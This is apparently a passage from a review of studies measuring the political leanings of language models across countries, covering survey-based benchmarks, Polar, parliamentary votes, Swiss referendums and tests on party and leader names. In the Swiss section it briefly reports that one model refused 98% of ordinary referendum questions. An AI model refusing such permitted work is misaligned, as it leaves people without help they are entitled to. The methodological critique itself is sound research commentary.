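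### Comparable questions and fixed dates

A comparison between countries works only if the questions measure the same thing in each. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance, which has several levels. Configural invariance means that the same questions group together in every country. Metric invariance means that each question is also equally closely related, across countries, to the value it is supposed to measure. If approval of divorce is a good sign of secular values in one country but reflects a change in the law in another, the same answer should not move both countries equally far along an axis.

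Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods (2016), who found that the value dimensions of the WVS lack both kinds of invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. This is a serious problem for the map because the dimensions are least reliable for the countries that American surveys leave out. It is less serious for comparisons on individual questions, which do not combine answers into a dimension. Even so, a single question can mean different things in different countries. The European Social Survey's questions on personal values have done better in tests of invariance, which is a good argument for comparing fewer countries at a time.

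Similarity scores can also mislead for a statistical reason. On questions from Pew and the WVS, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that a model's similarity to a group closely followed the entropy, or spread, of the group's answers. A country could therefore look similar to a model only because its people disagree a lot. The finding concerns older models, and models that nearly always give the same answer may behave differently. Anyone who ranks countries by similarity should still check whether the ranking simply follows how divided each country's people are.

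The most obvious weakness of the data is their age. Interviews for the seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, some of them during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the answers about whether science and technology make life better were given before most people had used a chatbot. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that models are closer to contemporary opinion than to opinion in earlier periods. If this continues, a newer model could score worse on the old wave because its answers have shifted with public opinion.

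Models have probably encountered the World Values Survey in their training data, and Wightman and colleagues warn that models may have memorised its questions, its published results and papers that use it to test models. This would matter most for prompts that ask what someone from a given country would answer, because a model could recall a percentage without being able to explain or argue for the view behind it. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which also uses the survey, describes the survey's timeliness and the representativeness of its samples as problems for the whole field.

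### Regional surveys and political camps

Surveys designed for one region partly avoid these problems. Afrobarometer, run by a network of African research organizations, covered 39 countries in its ninth round. It asks people, for example, whether they identify more with their ethnic group or with their nation, a more promising question for studying Kenyan politics than any of the ten items on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Similar surveys cover Latin America (Latinobarómetro), the Arab world (Arab Barometer) and Asia (Asian Barometer).

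*SimBench* has already used Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, along with the European Social Survey and 17 other datasets. It asks instruction-tuned models to state what percentage of a group would choose each answer. Its score is:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / distance of an even spread)

A model scores 0 if it does only as well as an even spread, and 100 if its predictions are perfect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80, and ten models scored below 0. Models were better at predicting answers to ordinary opinion questions, including Afrobarometer's, than choices in moral dilemmas or gambles. All the questions were in English, so the results don't measure how a model would answer in Swahili or Spanish.

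One experiment in *SimBench* comes close to testing how well models predict the answers of political camps. For five large surveys, it compared models' scores on groups within the population with their scores on the general population. Scores fell by 9.91 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 4.97 for political affiliation or ideology, and 1.24 for gender. The benchmark selected questions on which the groups differ most, so these drops are probably larger than usual. The political figure combines all five surveys, including the American OpinionQA, so it doesn't measure how well models predict the answers of, say, supporters of Ghana's two main parties.

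The tests built on the WVS do not fill this gap. Zhao and colleagues group people by continent, type of area and education, while Rystrøm and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues group them by country or language. Wightman and colleagues ask the models the European survey's question about where respondents place themselves between left and right, but don't use people's answers to group them. These studies can therefore show how close a model's answers are to those of Bulgarians or people with doctorates, but not whether they are closer to those of left-wing or right-wing Bulgarians.

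Researchers could recover some political camps from existing WVS data, since the survey asks respondents which party they would vote for. Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions about party systems because the same wording has to work in every country, but researchers could still use the answers to group respondents. For example, they could calculate how Brazilian supporters of a given party answered the shared questions, then test whether a model can answer as one of them. The average sample is about 1,480 people per country (94,728 / 64), so a party with 10% support would have around 150 supporters in the sample, enough for a rough comparison.

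This would show how a country's parties differ on the WVS questions used everywhere, but it would not add questions missing from the survey. Indian respondents could be sorted by party, yet a model would still not be asked about a single civil code. Zhao and colleagues removed the country modules where such a question might have appeared.

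## Tests built from a country's own politics

Party programmes, parliamentary votes and referendums cover many of the local issues that international surveys leave out, and they show which side each party took. Researchers can use them to check whether a model's answers are closer to one Dutch or South Korean party's positions than to another's, instead of comparing the model with a country's average citizen. But these records exist only in some countries, and several of the tests built on them still place the results on a left-right axis.

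### Polar: parallel American and South Korean tests

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, compared 38 models on American and South Korean political content. Their main source was the Manifesto Project, a database of statements from the programmes of more than 1,300 parties in 67 countries, labelled by subject and political direction. They used statements from 2016 to 2024, filled gaps with press releases, policy briefs and news articles, and paired statements on opposite sides of an issue.

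Each item has a neutral opening and three possible endings. One item opens with "A modern framework for labor should be designed to". Its left-wing ending is about higher wages and union rights, its right-wing ending is about more flexible labour laws, and its irrelevant ending is about organising handwritten labels in storage boxes. The irrelevant ending is included to check whether the model follows the text at all.

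The researchers do not ask the model for an opinion. They calculate how probable it finds each ending, adjusted for length, and compare the two political ones:

position = share of items where the right-wing ending is more probable − share where the left-wing ending is

Each model receives a score from −1 to 1 on an economic axis (left to right) and another on a sociocultural axis (progressive to conservative). Each axis is made up of four issue categories. A model that assigns a higher probability to the left-wing ending in 64% of items and to the right-wing ending in 36% scores −0.28.

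A model can't refuse this test, and the result doesn't depend on how a researcher asks for an opinion. But the method needs token probabilities, so the study covers only open models, not the commercial systems most people use. Of the 38 models, 23 are general ones from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 families, and 15 specialise in Korean.

There are 1,004 items from American politics and 1,009 from South Korean politics. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to translate every item into the other language and corrected the translations where necessary, which gave them 4,026 items in all. The models' average scores were:

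| Items and axis | In English | In Korean |
|---|---|---|
| American, economic | −0.28 | −0.16 |
| South Korean, economic | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| American, sociocultural | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| South Korean, sociocultural | −0.05 | 0.01 |

On the American items in English, every model leaned left and progressive, with economic scores from −0.36 to −0.03 and sociocultural scores from −0.23 to −0.05. On the South Korean items in Korean, scores fell on both sides of zero, from −0.15 to 0.16 on the economic axis and from −0.10 to 0.10 on the sociocultural axis.

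Kim and colleagues conclude that a preference found in one country's politics may not carry over to another's. The table supports this, but the effect of the country is smaller than it first appears, and the language of the test mattered at least as much. The original American and South Korean sets differ by 0.29 on the economic axis, but they are also in different languages. The difference is 0.08 when both are in English and 0.17 when both are in Korean. Changing only the language moves the American items by 0.12 and the South Korean items by 0.21.

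### When a score near zero means weak Korean

Kim and colleagues suggest that language changes the cultural cues a model relies on. But part of the effect may simply come from models being bad at Korean. A model that struggles to tell the two political endings apart in Korean will favour each side about half the time and score close to zero.

The scores of individual models fit this explanation. When the American items were in Korean instead of English, the general models' average economic score moved from −0.30 to −0.14, while the Korean-specialised models' average moved only from −0.26 to −0.19. A.X-4.0, the largest of the Korean-specialised models, stayed at −0.33. The small Korean model ko-gpt-trinity moved in the opposite direction, from −0.03 in English to −0.22 in Korean.

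On the South Korean items, the Korean-specialised models averaged −0.02 in Korean and −0.19 in English. These models presumably understand Korean well, so poor comprehension of Korean can't explain the whole effect. The translations may have changed the tone of some statements, or the models may have learned different political associations in each language.

The study's overall measure of balance has the same weakness. It multiplies the percentage of items on which the model avoids the irrelevant ending by 1 − |position|, which rewards a model for favouring the two sides equally. On the American items, ko-gpt-trinity scored highest of the 38 models, at 87.64 against an average of 75.68. The irrelevant ending is supposed to expose models that do not understand the text, but telling labour policy from storage boxes is much easier than telling two labour policies apart.

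A balanced average can also hide opposite preferences. On the South Korean items, models leaned right on the market economy (0.18) and left on labour (−0.16), which partly cancel out on the economic axis. The sociocultural scores may contain little information about individual models. A model that chose at random on all 503 South Korean sociocultural items would typically score about 1/√503 ≈ 0.04 from zero, and the actual scores have a standard deviation of 0.04.

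It is also unclear how well these probabilities predict the answers a user would get. The study includes 14 models before and after fine-tuning. On the American items, 11 of the 14 were slightly further right on the economic axis after fine-tuning, and none moved by more than 0.04. Aldahoul and colleagues, who asked models to vote and answer survey questions, had found that tuning moved three model families well to the left. Polar may partly measure how common a phrase such as "raise wages" is in the training text. Kim and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of political beliefs.

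They suggest that fine-tuning for safety and inclusion might explain the strong left-progressive preferences on welfare and minorities. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B support this only for minorities. Fine-tuning moved the model's score on gender, minorities and equality from −0.26 to −0.36, but its welfare score was already −0.49 before fine-tuning and was −0.46 afterwards.

### Fitting North Korea into the American categories

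Polar includes many disputes that would not appear in an American questionnaire, but Kim and colleagues sort both countries' disputes into the same eight categories to keep the countries comparable. International relations covers policy towards North Korea, exchange with it and unification, alongside public diplomacy and development aid. National defence covers joint military exercises with the United States and the deterrence of North Korean nuclear weapons. North Korean defectors come under the category for gender, minorities and equality, which contains abortion and racial discrimination in the American set.

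The benchmark includes questions about North Korea, an issue that divides the main South Korean parties, but this arrangement gives them no separate score. International relations and defence supply 246 of the 503 items on the South Korean sociocultural axis, so a model that takes a hard line on North Korea but is liberal on gender and free speech could score close to zero. The two category scores help, but neither covers North Korea alone.

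The labels also change meaning between the countries. In the American set, the coding scheme counts support for international cooperation as progressive. In South Korea, "progressive" is usually associated with engagement with the North. A model that consistently favoured strong alliances could therefore look progressive on NATO and conservative on joint exercises with the United States. Somebody has to decide whether friendliness towards a particular country is progressive, because the Manifesto Project's codes for special relationships with other countries appear on both sides of Polar's scheme.

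It makes sense to follow South Korean usage when testing South Korean content, but the average scores on international relations, −0.09 for the American items and −0.02 for the South Korean ones, then don't measure the same attitude. Kim and colleagues could keep the shared axes for issues that exist in both countries, such as the minimum wage and corporate tax, and use the items they already have to report a separate score for North Korea.

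Their method of allocating items to categories also needed more local judgement. They gave more items to categories where a lower share of bills passed, which they treated as a sign of political conflict. American bills on gender, minorities and equality passed most often, at 27.55%, so that category, which includes abortion and LGBTQ rights, got the fewest items, though few Americans would call these their country's least contested issues. The effect is limited because every category has between 110 and 134 items.

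### Parliamentary votes in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain

David Rozado notes in his study of European politics that American topics do not transfer. Parliamentary records provide local topics that researchers do not have to choose themselves. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* uses 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian motions and 2,480 Spanish initiatives, along with the votes of 15 Dutch, nine Norwegian and ten Spanish parties.

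The researchers gave each model the part of a motion that proposes an action, without the persuasive introduction, and told it to vote for or against. In the Spanish test, the model could also abstain. They then placed models and parties on one map, using expert ratings from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. Its economic and cultural axes resemble the two scales that Marks and colleagues used. Parties further right or more traditional score higher.

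The researchers first fitted a regression relating votes to expert ratings, using only the parties, and then used it to convert each model's votes into coordinates. To test the regression, they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes. The predictions accounted for between 81% and 97% of the variation in the ratings.

That is good evidence that the method can place parties, but not that it can place models. The regression is fitted to at most 15 parties, all of which vote in politically meaningful patterns. If a weak model voted almost at random, the regression would still give it coordinates, probably near the middle. This could happen, since most of the models have seven to nine billion parameters and the best-known are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

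The paper concludes that the models hold centre-left, liberal-progressive positions in all three countries, but its Dutch results do not fit this description. On the economic axis, the models scored about 4 to 6, close to several centre-left parties. But on the cultural axis, they scored about 5 to 6, near the Christian democratic CDA and the ChristenUnie, while the progressive parties scored about 1 to 2. In Norway, the models were much closer to the progressive parties. In Spain, they formed a diagonal line nearest to the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties, and well away from the conservative PP and the far-right Vox.

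A second measure, how often a model votes the same way as each party, gives a more consistent result. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. This could partly reflect a general tendency to vote in favour. Most motions call for government action, and a model that approved nearly everything would agree most with whichever parties supported the most motions. Researchers would need to compare each model with a hypothetical voter who always votes in favour to rule this out.

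The study's most useful experiment needs no axis. The researchers gave models the same motion again but said which party had proposed it:

party effect = % of motions supported with the party's name − % supported without it

If a model supports 60% of motions with no party named and 45% when the same motions are attributed to Vox, the effect is −15 points. Most models supported motions less when they were attributed to a right-wing party, and this effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Llama2-7B, however, became more supportive whichever party was named, and Mistral-7B became less supportive when motions were attributed to nearly any of the Norwegian parties.

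Because the text of the motion stays the same, this experiment separates a model's response to the party from its response to the policy. A person might reasonably consider who proposed a vaguely worded motion when judging its purpose. But voters who use an assistant to summarise or assess proposals should know that the party's name can change its assessment.

### The Swiss questionnaire and the referendums

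Barmettler, an independent researcher, tested models on Swiss politics in two ways. He gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. He also asked nine leading models to vote in 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. For the referendums, he used the government's official texts and the parties' voting recommendations. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referendum questions in the main test, which left eight models.

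For each model, Barmettler correlated how far right the six main parties are with how much the model agreed with them. A negative correlation means that the model agreed less with parties further to the right. The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire and 0.34 on the referendums, and all eight models had a higher correlation on the referendums. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

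He concludes that models support progressive principles in the abstract but become more centrist when they face concrete decisions. The shift is clear, but this explanation is doubtful because Smartvote's questions are already quite concrete. One asks about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, while the main referendum test gave the models only a short summary. The two tests also cover different issues, and one allows four answers while the other allows two.

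At least two of the models appear centrist because they rejected most proposals, whether progressive or conservative. Grok 4.20 voted yes in only three of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large in eight, and both rejected the two kinds of proposal at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that nearly always votes no will disagree with them more. Barmettler recognises this voting pattern as an aversion to change rather than a political leaning.

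Other models may look centrist because they remember the referendum results. GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome in 97.9% of the referendums and another model did so in 95.8%. Swiss voters tend to follow the recommendations of parties in the centre more often than those of parties at either end, so a model that simply repeated the outcomes could appear to shift towards the centre. Barmettler accepts that the models may have remembered the results, but says that this would not explain the shift. For Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, he found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after the model's release, but there were only eight of these for each model. GPT-5.4 is too recent for such a check.

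Across the eight models, a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict whether it sided with the left or the right in the referendums, though such a small sample could have missed a moderate relationship. Anyone who had used only the questionnaire would have described these models very differently, so the study is still a strong warning against drawing conclusions from a single test.

Switzerland also allows an unusually good test of whether a model's answers depend on the language of the question, because the government publishes the referendum texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the referendums, Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58.3% and Mistral Large on 50%. Llama answered yes 94% of the time in Italian and between 54% and 65% of the time in the other languages.

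These differences did not match the divide between German-speaking and French-speaking voters, so a model that changes its vote with the language is not necessarily reflecting the views of the people who speak it. The results also suggest that the problem is largely gone from some of the best current models, at least for official texts in these four languages.

### Asking models about parties and leaders

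Lim and Röttger (2026) also separate the country from the language by comparing issues related to the United States and China in two languages. Other researchers ask models directly about political parties and leaders, which requires much less knowledge of a country's policy disputes.

In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of sentences that were identical except for the name of an American or Indian party or leader, and asked which sentence was "more logically plausible". Some sentences contained ordinary descriptions, such as "administrative prowess", and others contained extreme ones, such as rigging national elections. All the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding problems in models.

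Kumar and colleagues report "bias" rates above 91% for every model, but their definition inflates the figure. They asked each question three times and counted the response as biased if the model named one of the two parties or leaders every time. Only a refusal counted as unbiased. A model that chose between the two at random would therefore have a bias rate of 100%. They also report that ordinary descriptions produced more bias than extreme ones, but under this definition that means only that models refused less often.

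The direction of the choices is better evidence. Models linked positive descriptions with the Democrats 600 times and with the Republicans 48 times, a ratio of 12.5 to 1 (the paper reports 14). They linked negative descriptions with the Republicans 580 times and with the Democrats 43 times. A model choosing at random would not produce this pattern. But because the test forces a choice, a slight preference can produce the same answers as a strong one, so the ratio doesn't show how strong the preference is.

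Some choices may simply be accurate. The American leaders were Joe Biden, Barack Obama and John F. Kennedy for the Democrats, and Donald Trump, George W. Bush and Richard Nixon for the Republicans. If a model rates a sentence about political scandals as more plausible for Nixon than for Obama, the rating may reflect Watergate.

The Indian results do not form a similar pattern and would be hard to summarise as a preference for the left or the right. The Bharatiya Janata Party had the highest counts of both positive and negative associations. Among the leaders, more than 70% of the associations for Atal Bihari Vajpayee were positive, those for Indira and Rajiv Gandhi were mostly negative, and those for Narendra Modi were balanced.

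The study goes beyond Western politics mainly in its choice of names. The descriptions are the same for both countries, the prompts are all in English, and India's many regional parties are missing. A few of the extreme descriptions mention caste, but none concerns a real Indian policy dispute such as the proposed uniform civil code. The results therefore show how models write about Indian parties but don't measure the models' positions on the issues that divide those parties.

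### From left-right to democratic-authoritarian

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) replace the left-right axis with one based on how leaders gain and use power, for example whether they face free elections and independent courts. A left-wing government can be at either end of this axis. They argue that the usual tests assume democracy and cover only which policies a government should pursue.

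The researchers tested eight models in English and Mandarin. In one test, the models answered 39 questions about each of the current leaders of 197 countries, such as whether they approved of the leader's handling of the economy. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from −1 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable). They grouped the leaders as democratic or authoritarian according to V-Dem, a research project that classifies political systems.

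In English, the eight models averaged 0.11 for democratic leaders and −0.07 for authoritarian ones. In Mandarin, the averages were 0.21 and 0.10. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that all eight models were more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin. But the average for democratic leaders also rose, by 0.10 compared with 0.17, so more than half of the increase for authoritarian leaders looks like a general tendency to be more positive about leaders in Mandarin. The gap between the two groups narrowed for six models and widened slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Beta.

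A similar tendency could affect their test of authoritarian values, which uses the F-scale, a set of 30 statements that Theodor Adorno and colleagues published in 1950. Most models disagreed with the statements overall, but less so in Mandarin. Agreement always counts as authoritarian, so a model that tends to agree with any statement in Mandarin would appear more authoritarian in that language. The F-scale also comes from research on Americans. One statement is that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children. Where this is a conventional opinion, agreement may be weaker evidence of someone's view of dictatorship.

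An axis about democracy is useful for countries that American categories describe badly. Pan and Xu, for instance, found that attitudes to democratic and authoritarian institutions were one of the main dimensions of Chinese opinion. But the axis can't replace local political categories, because it places Swedish Social Democrats and Swedish conservatives at the same end and omits most of what they argue about.

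Buyl and colleagues (2026) also use political figures, comparing how models describe them, and argue that models reflect the ideology of their creators. Barmettler summarises this line of research as showing that Chinese models favour centralised government and Western ones favour liberal democracy. His own results seem to contradict that finding, since he found no relation between a model's country of origin and its position on the Swiss questionnaire.

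Both findings could be right. A Swiss questionnaire asks mostly about policy within an established democracy, and Chinese developers have little reason to steer their models on such questions. The scores for world leaders do not show a simple national divide either. In English, the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 favoured democratic leaders over authoritarian ones by 0.18 and 0.19, compared with 0.15 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Mandarin, DeepSeek's gap fell to 0.05, but the French model Ministral-8B had the smallest gap, 0.04. An average over 197 leaders could still hide special treatment of a few, including China's own.

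### What each kind of test requires

These tests depend on different political institutions, which limits where researchers can use them.

| Material | What researchers need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing party statements | Published programmes and people who can pair and label the statements | Parties that do not differ much on policy |
| Parliamentary votes | Recorded votes, several parties and expert ratings of them | Votes that are unrecorded or not free |
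| Candidate questionnaires | Many candidates who answer the same questions | Few countries have a well-established system |
| Referendums | Frequent votes, neutral texts and party recommendations | Hardly any country other than Switzerland has all three |
| Named parties or leaders | A list of names and descriptions | Results show reputations rather than policy positions |

Party statements are the easiest of the policy-based sources to extend to other countries, since the Manifesto Project already covers 67. They would work less well in Kenya, where politicians often form new alliances before an election and voters may choose a party for its leader or regional base. A researcher could find opposing statements in the manifestos, but a model's choice between them might reveal little about which Kenyans its answers favor.

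Votes are useful because parties had to take a position on a real proposal, but they show what a party wants only if it could vote freely. A party in a coalition may support a compromise it dislikes, and opposition parties in the British House of Commons often vote against government bills for tactical reasons. India has plenty of parties, but its parliament decides many bills by voice vote, which doesn't record who voted which way. Outside Europe, researchers would also need another source of expert ratings to draw a map of the parties, or would have to report agreement with each party without one.

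All of the policy-based tests need local experts. For party statements, the experts identify which positions are really opposed and what a label such as "progressive" means in that country. For votes, they judge whether a split vote reflects political disagreement or tactics.

None of this material exists for a country like China, which has no competing party programmes or contested national votes. Researchers can still compare how models describe Chinese leaders, but that leaves out disagreements among ordinary people. The nearest substitute is a questionnaire written by people who follow the country's debates, like the one from Peking University. This method works without parties or free votes, but only if respondents feel safe answering honestly.
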